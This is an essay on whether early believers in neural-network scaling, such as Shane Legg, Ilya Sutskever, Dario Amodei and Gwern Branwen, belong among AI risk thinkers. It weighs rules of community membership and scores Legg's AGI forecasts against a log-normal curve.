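# Whether the AI scaling pioneers count as AI risk thinkers

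## What is being counted, and why membership matters

The AI scaling pioneers are the few people who expected neural networks to gain general abilities mainly by growing larger, when most AI researchers did not. The three central researchers in that history are Shane Legg of DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei of OpenAI. The essayist Gwern Branwen wrote its best-known account. All four have also spoken about the danger of advanced AI, though at different times and in different circles, and people disagree about whether they belong among the thinkers who made AI risk their subject.

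The disagreement matters because of the claim that people who worried early about an AI catastrophe foresaw the progress of deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) when the experts did not. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews (2026) concludes that their foresight has earned them a hearing on what comes next.

Testing such a claim requires a list of people. A 2016 survey asked machine learning researchers when AI would reach various milestones. Because their answers were recorded, Levermore (2023) could score them in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, and he judged that the experts had done fairly well on narrow tasks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* is a similar exercise on a group it loosely describes as junior AI professionals who think human-level AI might have horrible consequences.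 Their median forecasts on benchmarks of AI research were mostly right. Neither exercise shows who foresaw deep learning, since it had already taken over the field by 2016, but a critic can count the misses as well as the hits in both. No such list exists for "the people who worried about AI risk" in 2005 or 2010, and anyone who compiles one today already knows who turned out to be right.

### The scaling hypothesis

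A neural network is a program in which many simple units pass numbers to one another through connections whose adjustable strengths are called parameters. Engineers train the network by showing it examples, measuring its error and adjusting every parameter slightly to reduce that error. They can increase the number of parameters, the amount of data and the computation spent on training. According to the scaling hypothesis, simple networks become generally intelligent mainly through growth in these three quantities. The hypothesis grew out of connectionism, the older view that intelligence arises from large networks of simple units that learn.

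The case that made the idea famous was GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020. It had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as its predecessor GPT-2, and its only training task was to predict the next piece of text. Nobody had programmed it to translate or do sums, yet it could do both, to a degree, after seeing a few examples in its input. Gwern's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, from the same year, gives the curve that its error followed:

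loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

Here C is the computation used in training, measured in petaflop/s-days (one is a thousand trillion operations per second, kept up for a day). GPT-3 used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, which gives a loss of about 1.73. A thousand times more computation would give about 1.24, so each tenfold increase cuts the loss by roughly a tenth.

The formula covers only prediction error. Gwern connects it to intelligence with a further argument, which follows a network through its training. By his figures, which he notes are illustrative, a random guesser needs 8 bits to encode each character of English. Learning how often each letter occurs reduces that to about 5 bits, and learning which words occur together reduces it to below 3. At around 2 bits, the network's sentences begin to make sense. Humans need about 0.7 bits, and the remaining gap comes from whatever the network still gets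 wrong, such as who is alive or dead in a story, whether ice cream melts in a freezer, or what a schemer will do next. To close the gap, the network would have to master all of it. Gwern himself had long found this argument unconvincing, because the necessary text might not exist, the curve might flatten, or abstraction might need an entirely different design.

Gwern also separated two versions of the hypothesis. In the strong version, once researchers find one scalable design, they can train ever larger copies and more sophisticated behaviour will follow. In the weak version, AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system that can do roughly any cognitive task a person can) needs many separate modules, each of which must be invented before it can be scaled. Gwern attributed the weak version to DeepMind to explain why OpenAI, not DeepMind, had built GPT-3. Someone who "foresaw scaling" may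 have believed either version. Believers in either version want more computers but would spend additional money differently, and the success of one plain design trained on text supports the strong version much more than the weak one.

Naming a year for AGI should not make someone a scaling pioneer, because plenty of people name years without any theory of how AGI will come about. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that machine learning researchers first contacted in 2019 put the chance of human-level machine intelligence at 50% by 2060, which they could do without holding any view about large networks. Believing in neural networks doesn't imply expecting AGI soon either. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio won the Turing Award for their work on deep learning, but until they changed their minds in 2023, both thought Legg "pretty crazy" for giving even odds on human-level AI by 2028, as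 Legg told TIME that year.

A record of worrying about AI is not, by itself, evidence that someone expected scaling. According to Burden (2023) in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and deliberately left open how anyone would build it. His best-known example, a machine that turns the Earth into paperclips because someone told it to make paperclips, applies equally to a neural network or a program of hand-written logic. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, by contrast, predicted the technological singularity for 2045 and was optimistic about people's ability to control the machines.

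### The two communities around 2010

The AI risk community of 2010 was small. Eliezer Yudkowsky had founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to build a safe advanced AI. It later turned to the dangers of AI, and later still renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Bostrom had founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Around them were the readers of LessWrong, a web forum that Yudkowsky started. According to Burden, their work before 2014 was largely theoretical, and they asked what an ideally rational agent would do with a badly chosen goal. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a sympathiser, said in May 2011 that their main achievement was to have raised the question at all, and that the AI developers he talked to were not necessarily aware of the problem (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011).

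This circle did not give neural networks special standing. Yudkowsky's November 2008 post "Logical or Connectionist AI?" treats the two approaches as just two of many possible designs, according to the summary that MinibearRex (2012) reposted on LessWrong. Readers still disagree about whether he was dismissing neural networks or only the inference that a program which resembles the brain in one respect will share its intelligence. On either reading, he was not recommending that anyone build larger neural networks.

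Mainstream machine learning means the researchers who publish in the field's main conferences and journals, and the opinions most of them held at the time. Around 2010, few of them expected much from neural networks either. Gwern wrote ten years later that everyone who genuinely believed in deep learning would have fitted into a moderate-sized conference room. This is a partisan's quip rather than a count, but Sutskever remembered the same mood in an interview Gwern quotes. The networks that did attract some notice had one or two million parameters and recognized handwritten digits.

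These researchers may not have published everything they thought. In the comments under his late-2009 blog post *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg said that most AGI researchers he knew kept the term "AGI" out of their papers because they feared academic colleagues would call them cranks. If he was right, anyone who takes the papers of 2010 at face value will underrate the experts.

The two groups overlapped. In October 2013 MIRI held a long discussion of its strategy with three people it called members of the effective altruism community, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good. One was Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student in computer science at Stanford, who argued against Yudkowsky that statistical methods could be very robust and that logical approaches were unlikely to scale up to human-level AI. Despite this disagreement, he fits both descriptions. Hans Moravec,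 a roboticist, belonged to neither group. In 1998, before the Singularity Institute existed, he predicted from the falling price of hardware that computers cheap enough for ordinary researchers would rival the human brain in the 2020s.

The AI safety community has no formal membership. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises an ethnographic study by Ahmed and colleagues, which found close-knit networks, a shared jargon, and heavy reliance on trust and reputation. All of these are matters of degree. It also matters when someone began working on AI risk. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), AI safety took shape as a formal field only from the mid-2010s. From then on, a researcher could work on AI risk as an ordinary job in a laboratory, so doing that work was weaker evidence of an early interest in the subject.

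### Four people and their dates

Shane Legg left software engineering to do a doctorate in AI. In 2010 he founded DeepMind in London with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. He was its chief scientist, and became chief AGI scientist when Google merged the company with Google Brain in 2023.

Ilya Sutskever studied under Hinton in Toronto and co-wrote the paper on AlexNet, the image-recognition network that people usually treat as the start of the deep learning revolution. He co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and was its chief scientist when it announced GPT-3.

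Dario Amodei was a biophysics post-doc at Stanford when he took part in MIRI's 2013 discussion. He later led research at OpenAI and now heads the AI company Anthropic. He also co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) credits with turning the philosophers' worries into a technical agenda.

Gwern Branwen is the pen name of an independent writer who publishes long essays on his website. He became interested in AI around 2004.

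| Year | Post or publication |
|---|---|
| 2000 | Yudkowsky founds the Singularity Institute |
| 2003 | Legg begins his doctorate in Lugano, Switzerland |
| 2005 | Bostrom founds the Future of Humanity Institute |
| 2008 | Legg completes his thesis, "Machine Super Intelligence" |
| 2009 | Legg, now a post-doc at University College London, publishes his year-end review of predictions |
| 2010 | Legg co-founds DeepMind |
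| 2011 | LessWrong publishes an interview with Legg |
| 2012 | Sutskever co-writes the AlexNet paper |
| 2013 | Amodei takes part in MIRI's strategy discussion |
| 2014 | Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence* |
| 2015 | Sutskever co-founds OpenAI |
| 2016 | Amodei co-writes "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" |
| 2018 | Amodei co-writes "AI and Compute", on the growth of computation in AI training |
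| 2020 | Amodei co-writes "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models"; Amodei and Sutskever co-write the GPT-3 paper; Gwern publishes *The Scaling Hypothesis* |

### Kinds of foresight and rules of membership

A forecast is a statement about the future with a date attached. It is more useful when it rules out more outcomes. "Computers will be cleverer one day" rules out very little, so it is a weak forecast.

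A bet is a commitment of career or money to an outcome. It takes more commitment than stating a view, but it is a poor measure of confidence, because people sensibly bet on long shots when they have little to lose. Gwern saw OpenAI's position this way. OpenAI had far less money than DeepMind and could never have won by DeepMind's methods, so it would have lost even if it had not bet on scaling. It also matters what the bet was on. Someone who gave up a career in 2008 to prevent an AI disaster was betting that AI would matter a great deal, but not necessarily that larger neural networks would be the reason.

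An endorsement is agreement given after the main evidence is in, so it may show good judgement and a willingness to admit error, but not foresight. For the strong version of the scaling hypothesis, the obvious dividing line is GPT-3, in May 2020, though the line is blurred because "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" had appeared that January. AlexNet settled a more modest claim in 2012, that neural networks could beat rival methods at recognising images.

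As for who counts as an AI risk thinker, the disputes turn on three possible rules.

Under the strict rule, a person counts as an AI risk thinker only if they worked or wrote within the AI risk community before making their forecast or bet. For example, Anna would count if she wrote for the Singularity Institute in 2007 and predicted in 2010 that larger networks would learn to write fluent prose.

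Under the prior-concern rule, a person counts if they were on record as fearing catastrophe from advanced AI before they made the forecast or bet, whether or not they associated with other AI risk thinkers. If Ben, a chip designer who has never heard of the Institute, told a newspaper in 2005 that thinking machines could wipe out humanity and put his savings into a neural network company in 2011, he would count under this rule but not under the strict one.

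Under the ever-concerned rule, a pioneer counts as an AI risk thinker if they have ever voiced the fear. Carla stakes her career on large networks in 2012 and first calls them a threat to humanity in 2023, so she counts only under this rule.

A person can pass the strict rule without passing the prior-concern rule. For example, a programmer who joined the Singularity Institute in 2001, when it still hoped to build advanced AI, could qualify without ever having voiced a fear. Under both rules, membership also depends on which forecast or bet is at issue, because the same person can be an outsider when making one and a member by the next. Moving from the prior-concern rule to the ever-concerned rule can only add names. That may raise the community's share of credit (the fraction of those who foresaw scaling who are members) and still lower its hit rate (the fraction of members who foresaw scaling),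 because many people who began to worry in 2023 had not foreseen it.

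## Three answers to where the pioneers belong

Writers who discuss the scaling pioneers seldom explain how they decide which group the pioneers belong to. Some count them as AI risk thinkers because the pioneers moved in the same circles or took up the same cause. Others see them as machine learning researchers who were bolder than their colleagues. A third view, which comes mainly from Gwern, places them in a small, separate tradition that neither community took seriously in time.

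### As AI risk thinkers

The best-known recent case for the AI risk community is Matthews's post, which he also published on the Effective Altruism Forum on 15 April 2026. He was a journalist when he went to his first EA Global, the effective altruism movement's conference, in 2015. He knew effective altruists mainly as people who paid for malaria nets and campaigned against cages for hens, so he was surprised that most of his conversations there were about AI. The main panel, on machines taking over, featured Bostrom, Nate Soares of MIRI, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Elon Musk. Matthews came away afraid that speculation about a technology that didn't exist was distracting a movement that could do a great deal for poor people and animals, and he said so in an article for Vox.

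Matthews remembers meeting Chris Olah, who then worked on AI at Google, Amanda Askell, who was writing a philosophy doctorate, and Buck Shlegeris, who was a software engineer at PayPal. Olah went on to more or less found mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the parts of a neural network compute, and co-founded Anthropic. Askell is responsible for the personality of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Shlegeris founded Redwood Research, which does technical work on AI safety. Matthews now thinks each of them made a heavy personal bet on the importance of AI over the following decade. He thought it was a poor bet at the time, but it has turned out better than he ever imagined.

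Matthews writes that they were united by an openness to the idea that AI could matter enormously, would probably improve quickly and might well remake society, so that helping people adapt to it was among the most important things to do with a career. He doesn't claim that they agreed about the dangers, and he points out that Askell and Shlegeris had not yet turned to AI safety full-time in 2015. He had been sceptical himself partly because he trusted institutions. He had reasoned that if the danger were real, computer scientists would be issuing joint statements and insurers would be getting ready. He now thinks those institutions either forecast badly or had little reason to try. So he trusts "this specific community of people" much more than he did, though he calls that a blunt heuristic. He has a stake in this verdict because he now works for the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy,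 a large funder of AI safety, but he also had a stake in the opposite verdict, which he had published.

Matthews doesn't name Legg, Sutskever, Amodei or Gwern, and he doesn't say that his three acquaintances expected plain networks to improve with size. Anyone who wants to credit the community with foreseeing scaling has to count the pioneers as members.

The blogger henryaj does that in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, a reply to Matthews. He calls Amodei an early effective altruist and says that a small cadre of effective altruists worked out the scaling laws early, which made it much less risky to spend hundreds of millions of dollars training a single model. He accuses people who feared the technology of giving its builders what they needed most, though he concedes that all of it might have happened without them. He joined the movement himself around 2013 and has no obvious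 reason to flatter it. But he is careless with details. He places Matthews at Vox, which Matthews had left, and says that AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, played Atari games. He also gives no date or evidence for calling Amodei "early", and the argument about Amodei depends on both.

Another argument rests on the AI risk community's influence, and it applies even if the pioneers never joined that community. On 3 February 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted on Twitter that Yudkowsky had in his opinion done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else (reproduced in the newsletter Smoking Robot, 2023). He wrote that Yudkowsky got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind find funding when the subject was far outside respectable opinion, and was "critical in the decision to start openai". If he is right, the AI risk community helped both Legg's company and Sutskever's, whatever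 the two men thought of it.

Other writers support the part about DeepMind. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* says Yudkowsky helped introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder. Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, describes how Yudkowsky helped connect the company with Thiel, a technology investor, and inspired one of its co-founders. The main support for the part about OpenAI is Altman's own statement, which The Spectator repeats.

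Altman is well placed to know why he helped start OpenAI, but he was also answering a critic. Yudkowsky had been blaming Altman and other developers for the coming end of humanity, and Smoking Robot reads the post as Altman's retaliation. Telling a man who dreads AGI that nobody has done more to hasten it is an effective insult, so Altman had a reason to exaggerate. The claim is more believable because Altman shared the fear at the time. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* quotes a 2015 blog post in which he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

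Even taken at face value, Altman's post credits Yudkowsky with spreading interest in AGI and opening doors, but doesn't mention neural networks or their size. A founder who gets money through an introduction to an investor still has to decide what to build with it. Yudkowsky also didn't always pass on his fears to the people he influenced. Hagey recounts that he began by wanting to speed up the singularity, so someone he inspired early on could have picked up that ambition without the worry.

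### As machine learning researchers

People tend to assume this answer rather than argue for it, and Sutskever is its most useful example. He was Hinton's student and wrote his doctoral thesis on training recurrent neural networks. His ties to the risk community were much harder to see. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, Fortune (2023) reported that at least two of the directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism, but it could not say whether Sutskever, who had reportedly led the move, did too.

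*The Scaling Hypothesis* quotes an interview in which Sutskever said that the ideas behind deep learning "were all there". The field lacked labelled data, computation, and the conviction that the existing ideas would work if someone combined them on a large enough scale. By this account, the pioneers used ideas that already existed in their own field.

Much of the history in Gwern's essay fits that account, though he used it for a different purpose. He compares GPT-3 with a pattern that language researchers had described in papers from 2001, 2007 and 2017, in which one method trails its rivals when data are scarce and overtakes them as data accumulate. Researchers at the Chinese company Baidu published an early paper on scaling in 2017, about two years before OpenAI's "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models". So henryaj's cadre of effective altruists may have done the most influential work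 on scaling, but they were not the first to work on it. AlexNet ran on two graphics cards that had sold for $500 each at launch. GPT-3 was a transformer, a type of network that Google researchers had introduced in 2017, and Gwern thought its particular design was already obsolete. Microsoft had built a 17-billion-parameter language model before GPT-3 appeared.

A researcher who had never heard of MIRI could have followed all of this in the ordinary literature and concluded that larger networks would keep getting better.

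The usual reply is that hardly anyone in the field did conclude that. Gwern recalls eminent researchers explaining in 2014, 2015 and 2016 why brute force could not work and why the fashionable methods were fundamentally flawed. He says each OpenAI system that relied on scale, from the first GPT to the third, met the same criticism. On 26 October 2020, 152 days after the GPT-3 paper, he noted that no other dense model (one that uses all its parameters on every input) had yet exceeded even the 17 billion parameters of Microsoft's model. He estimated that GPT-3 had cost about $5 million to train, which Google could easily have afforded, so he attributed the inaction to disbelief.

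Five months of silence is weak evidence of disbelief, because a large company can take that long to plan such a project. Gwern himself later wrote that DeepMind and Google Brain had both moved enormously towards scaling after May 2020. But his point about the preceding years doesn't depend on those five months, and Sutskever, who was there, remembers the same disbelief.

Sutskever was a mainstream researcher even though he rejected the mainstream opinion, because losing an argument with colleagues doesn't remove anyone from a profession. The field deserves credit for training him and for the tools he used, but not for its collective judgement, since most of its members disagreed with him on this question.

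Matthews compares a handful of impressive people from the risk community with what most computer scientists expected. A fair comparison would match the risk community's best forecasters with the field's best, or its typical member with a typical researcher. If the best were compared, Sutskever would be on the machine learning side unless someone could show that he belonged on the other.

### As a group of their own

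Gwern's answer, in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, starts by asking who in 2010 would have predicted that within ten years deep learning would drive out its rivals and grow to the size of GPT-3, with new abilities appearing along the way. He replies that only "a few diehard connectionists" would have, and that the rest of the AI community had written them off as deluded fanatics. He names Moravec, Schmidhuber, Sutskever, Legg and Amodei. Jürgen Schmidhuber is a computer scientist whose laboratory in Switzerland had been working on neural networks long before they became fashionable.

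Moravec is the best example for this view, since neither of the two communities can easily claim him. In 1998 he argued that research on intelligent machines had "marked time" for thirty of its first fifty years for lack of computing power. He expected that supercomputers would be fast enough early on, but that their owners would reserve them for more prestigious work such as physics simulations. AI researchers would have to wait until an affordable workstation, costing roughly $1,000, was fast enough. He forecast machines somewhere between a lizard and a mouse in the 2010s, and rivals to the human brain a decade later. In 2012 a graduate student trained AlexNet on a computer that Gwern prices at about $1,500. Moravec had reached his dates by extending a price trend, using no theory of AI risk and little of the machine learning of the day.

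In a 2023 LessWrong answer about whether Yudkowsky had dismissed neural networks, Gwern wrote that he, Yudkowsky and pretty much every other LessWrong reader who had looked at neural nets had got the timing wrong. As he remembered it, it had seemed obvious that neural networks must in principle be capable of general intelligence, because human brains are neural networks. But in 2008 even Schmidhuber, who promoted his laboratory's work tirelessly, had nothing better to show than success in a contest on simple handwritten digits, and general intelligence by that route looked extremely far off. Gwern wrote that everyone except Legg had been wrong about the prospects and timing of deep learning, and he faulted some of Legg's reasons too.

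This is the most damaging evidence against crediting the AI risk community with foreseeing deep learning. Someone who thinks neural networks will work only in the distant future has no reason to build large ones now, or to study how to make them safe. LessWrong readers and mainstream researchers made much the same mistake about timing. Gwern includes himself among those who were wrong, which makes him more believable than a member who recalls having been right. But he was recalling a mood from fifteen years earlier, and he gave no count of how many people held each view.

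Gwern later qualified his own list. In 2020 he counted Amodei among the five diehards, but in his 2023 answer he called him "a relative late-comer" who had published little and some of whose early views had aged badly. The later description fits the dates better, since Amodei was a biophysicist in 2010 and the AI community could hardly have written him off by then. Gwern also faulted Moravec for expecting too much of robots and for setting dates that were generally too early. He exempts only Legg outright from the general error.

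The five never formed a community with a shared forum and set of texts, as LessWrong did. Sutskever and Amodei worked together at OpenAI. Legg helped run its rival, DeepMind, whose approach Gwern describes as the weak version of the scaling hypothesis. In a 2020 comment, though, Gwern said he was unsure of Legg's own views at the time. Moravec came from robotics and an older generation.

The five all expected cheaper computation to make neural networks powerful fairly soon. Being connectionists does not distinguish them either, because Hinton had championed neural networks for decades and taught Sutskever, yet he is not on the list. He thought Legg's dates were crazy. Gwern drew up the list in 2020, when he could see who had been right.

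### The charge of circularity

The same complaint applies to Matthews's community. He defines its members as those "who were predicting transformative AI and associated dangers over a decade ago", so anyone without that belief was never a member. Praising the community's foresight then amounts to saying that the people who expected powerful AI expected powerful AI. Similarly, if a club admits only people who expect a crash in house prices, every member will have been right when the crash comes. That record follows from the admission rule and is no reason to ask the club about interest rates.

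Matthews's memory adds to the problem. He says he doesn't remember everyone he talked to in 2015, and the three he names all became prominent. Someone who gave up a good job for AI safety that year and achieved nothing would be much easier to forget.

A defender can accept all this and still answer that holding an unpopular belief which turns out true is some evidence of good judgement. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a group with good judgement has a 60% chance of being right on a question like this one, and a group with poor judgement a 20% chance. Learning that a group was right should then multiply the odds that its judgement is good by three:

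0.60 / 0.20 = 3

A reader who had given the group a 20% chance of good judgement (odds of 1 to 4) would raise that to about 43% (odds of 3 to 4). The reader would make this substantial change only once, however many members the group has, because the members shared a single belief and had largely picked it up from one another.

The calculation also assumes that the reader chose the group before knowing the result. Many fringe movements have made confident predictions about the future, and someone who looks back for one that was right will find it even if all of them were guessing. Matthews mentions the Extropians, an earlier circle of futurists, as a case where such speculation went badly wrong. Gwern's five could have been chosen in hindsight, but Matthews singled out the effective altruists' interest in AI in print in 2015, when he wrongly expected it to come to nothing.

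The better reply is to define the community by something other than the belief. Effective altruists did not have to care about AI, and many joined out of concern for global poverty. If these members later found the arguments about AI convincing, their belief was a result of membership rather than a condition of it. The 2015 conference would then be a reasonable sample to score.

Scoring it would mean including every attendee, however, even Matthews, who heard the arguments and judged them a distraction. He remembers that talk of AI dominated, but we can't tell from that how many attendees were persuaded. The date also limits what the exercise could show. By the summer of 2015 AlexNet was almost three years old, so an attendee who expected great things of AI might have been impressed by deep learning like anyone else. But as Matthews points out, the transformer and OpenAI did not yet exist,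 so it was still early enough to foresee how far scaling would go.

An earlier test could define the community as the people who were reading LessWrong around 2008 to 2010. They didn't have to believe in neural networks to belong, and Gwern's 2023 answer suggests that nearly all of those who had looked into the matter misjudged the timing. This definition removes the circularity, but it also removes most of the credit for foreseeing deep learning.

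Newer forecasts offer another way around the problem, because making them was not a condition of belonging to the group. Matthews points to Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, two analysts from the effective altruist milieu whose predictions at the end of 2024 for the following year were, he says, very accurate. Their main error was to expect AI companies to earn much less than they did. He also cites Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 report *Situational Awareness*, which projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026. When Matthews wrote, the total was on course for $650–700 billion, 25 to 35 per cent above a projection that many readers had found wildly aggressive.

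Daniel Kokotajlo published his essay "What 2026 Looks Like" in August 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. Collier (2026) calls its predictions "frighteningly accurate" in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. She was introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, so her verdict is weaker evidence than a blind scoring against rival forecasts would be.

These forecasts are a good reason to listen to Cotra, Wildeford, Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo about what comes next, which is Matthews's main advice. They have less to do with the pioneers, because they all came after GPT-3, when anyone could extend the curve. Showing that the risk community foresaw scaling requires forecasts from before 2020, and the best candidates come from the pioneers, whose membership in that community is in dispute.

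### Where the disagreement lies

Part of the dispute is about dates. People who count the pioneers as AI risk thinkers often go by what these men came to say later, while people who exclude them go by what they were saying when they placed their bets. Altman's blog post records his fear in the year that he and Sutskever co-founded OpenAI, but it doesn't show that Sutskever shared that fear. Each man needs his own dated statement of concern to compare with his own dated forecast or bet, because a concern that came after a bet can't have led to it.

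Even a pioneer who worried about AI risk first may have come to believe in scaling for other reasons. Moravec based his dates on the price of hardware. Sutskever could watch the networks on his own machines improve. Gwern was highly skeptical of scaling when he first became interested in AI, but conceded in 2020 that its advocates had been right. A person could therefore meet the strictest rule of membership without having got his belief in scaling from the AI risk community. To know whether someone did, we would have to know whether he would have believed in scaling if he had never come across Yudkowsky or LessWrong. Altman's post suggests that DeepMind might have struggled to raise money in that case, but not that Legg would have thought differently about computers.

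People also disagree about whether a bet is a forecast. Matthews treats a choice of career as a prediction that came true, but Askell and Shlegeris were betting only that AI would be important. Sutskever and Amodei bet more specifically on neural networks, though someone can spend years on a method without predicting how far it will go or by when. Gwern writes in his essay that he knows of nobody who predicted, in numbers, where GPT-3's new abilities would appear. If only dated forecasts count, the remaining pioneers are chiefly Moravec and Legg. If bets count as well, Sutskever and Amodei qualify, but then it is hard to leave out an investor like Thiel, who put money into DeepMind when few others would.

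## Shane Legg's forecasts and warnings

Legg's date for human-level AI is the clearest forecast that any of the four men made. He has given several versions of it, which differ in how sure he was and in what he expected to arrive. People tend to quote them as a single prediction because he has repeated the date so often.

### The forecast from 1999 to 2011

Legg told TIME in 2023 that he had made his prediction more than two decades earlier, while working as a software engineer, after reading Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. In a blog post at the end of 2010, he dated it to 1999, the year the book came out. TIME gives the prediction as a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028, but in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg wrote that he had spent ten years predicting roughly human-level AGI in 2025. He arrived at 2028 only in 2009, when he tried to put his beliefs into numbers.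 He still thought 2025 was the most likely year, but he gave the 2030s enough weight to raise the average to 2028. His 90% range ran from 2018 to 2036.

Tim Tyler, a commenter, pointed out that he had estimated the same year as Legg in October 2008. Legg's confidence was more unusual, and Carl Shulman, who took part in the AI risk discussion, objected to it under the post. Shulman argued that most people with comparable knowledge would not have picked the same years, so Legg needed a good explanation of why they disagreed with him. Legg answered that he knew very few people who followed theoretical neuroscience, cared about designing an AGI and thought about the growth of computing power. Those he had asked gave roughly similar estimates, though he conceded that this was quite likely a selection bias. Shulman then named Josh Tenenbaum, an expert on both AI and the mind, who disagreed very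 strongly. Legg replied, "Let's hope that he's right," and then dismissed Tenenbaum's field, cognitive science, as unlikely to help.

Shulman had the stronger argument here. In one survey of the period, 26 contributors to a volume on converging technologies gave a median date of 2085 for AI matching the human brain. When informed people disagree by half a century, 90% is a high probability to assign to an eighteen-year window, even if the middle of the window is right.

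Legg soon widened his forecast. In the interview that LessWrong published in 2011, he put the chance of human-level machine intelligence at 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, assuming no global catastrophe. This left a 10% chance that it would take until after 2050, whereas two years earlier he had left 10% for everything outside 2018 to 2036. Yet on 31 December 2011 he wrote on his blog that his forecast was once again unchanged. It was a log-normal distribution with a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025, assuming that "nothing crazy happens like a nuclear war".

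### What the 2011 distribution implies

A log-normal distribution is a lopsided curve that suits waiting times. It rules out negative waits and has a long tail on the late side, because a project can overrun by decades but can't finish before it starts. Two numbers fix its shape, μ and σ, which are the mean and the standard deviation of the logarithm of the wait:

mean = e^(μ + σ²/2)

median = e^μ

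mode = e^(μ − σ²)

Legg didn't state when the clock starts. If it starts at the end of 2011, his mean is a wait of 16 years and his mode a wait of 13. Multiplying the square of the mean by the mode makes σ cancel out, which leaves the cube of the median:

median = (16² × 13)^(1/3) ≈ 14.9 years

That is the very end of 2026. Dividing the mean by the mode gives σ:

σ = √(⅔ × ln(16/13)) ≈ 0.37

The middle 90% of the distribution then runs from the median divided by e^(1.645σ), about 1.84, to the median multiplied by the same factor. That range is 8.1 to 27.5 years, or roughly 2020 to 2039.

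The curve roughly agrees with Legg's LessWrong interview from the same year on the central date but differs on the extremes. It gives about a 2% chance of AGI by the end of 2018 and less than a 1% chance of no AGI by 2050, while Legg gave 10% for each in the interview. He had evidently thought hard about the central date and much less about the extremes, so it would be unwise to score him on them.

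A forecast with a fixed date also changes meaning each time the forecaster repeats it. If AGI has not arrived, the probability assigned to past years shifts to later ones, which raises the odds for each remaining year, but less time remains until 2028. The table shows how the two effects combine.

| Seen from | Chance of AGI by the end of 2028 on the 2011 curve, if it has not yet arrived | Chance Legg gave at the time |
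|---|---|---|
| End of 2011 | 64% | none stated beyond the curve itself |
| October 2023 | 50% | 50% |
| December 2025 | 36% | 50%, for "minimal AGI" |
| October 2026 | 29% | no new statement |

The 2023 figure comes from an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. IBTimes UK's *Google AI Chief Predicts Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Achieved* reports it as a 50-50 chance by 2028 and traces it to a 2011 blog post, which is two years too late. The figure matches the old curve almost exactly. *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?*, a list of expert opinions, reports that Legg also gave an 80% chance in 2023 of human-level AI within the following thirteen years. The curve gives about 88%, so he may now consider a long delay slightly more likely.

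His latest restatement, reportedly on Google DeepMind's own podcast in December 2025, is harder to compare. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that he told the presenter, Hannah Fry, there was a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028, meaning an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. He expected full AGI three to six years later. It would cover the whole range of human thought, including inventing scientific theories and composing symphonies. If the old forecast was about minimal AGI, Legg has kept the same date for a quarter of a century and grown more confident of it than his own curve would justify. If it was about full AGI, the date has slipped into the early 2030s. His 2009 phrase, "roughly human level", fits the minimal version better, but he didn't separate the two at the time.

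As of October 2026, Legg's forecast is still open. The year he considered most likely has passed without general agreement that AGI has arrived, but he put about half of his probability on later dates, and even an arrival in 2038 would fall within his 90% range. He also predicted in 2009 that sceptics would deny AGI had happened when it did, so a dispute about whether some system qualifies would not count against him either. The forecast is therefore hard to refute before the late 2030s, but it looks less eccentric than it once did. According to TIME, when Hinton and Bengio changed their minds in 2023, they predicted human-level AI in five to twenty years, which puts Legg's date at the early end of their range.

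### The proto-AGI forecast

Legg's December 2011 post also made a shorter-term prediction, and its deadline has passed. He expected to see an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, by the end of 2019. It would have basic vision, sound processing, movement control and language. It would have learnt essentially all of these abilities, and it would solve a range of simple problems, including novel ones.

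By the deadline, each of these abilities existed in some learnt system. GPT-2 could write passable paragraphs, neural networks recognised images and transcribed speech in ordinary consumer products, and OpenAI had trained a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube. But Legg had forecast a single system with all of these abilities, and nobody had built one. The famous systems of 2020 didn't meet the description either. GPT-3 came close to solving novel problems, but it handled only text. DeepMind's Agent57 outscored a human benchmark on 57 Atari games, but it had to learn each game separately.

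The first system to match Legg's forecast well was probably Gato, which DeepMind presented in 2022. A single network played Atari games, captioned pictures, held simple conversations and stacked blocks with a robot arm, though it could not process sound. Two LessWrong readers who revisited the forecast said Gato fulfilled it, or very nearly did. One guessed that somebody who had really tried could have built something similar in 2019. That may be right, but Legg had predicted what he would see, and he was chief scientist of a company with good reason to try. Gato came two or three years later than he forecast, but he was right that all the parts would be learned.

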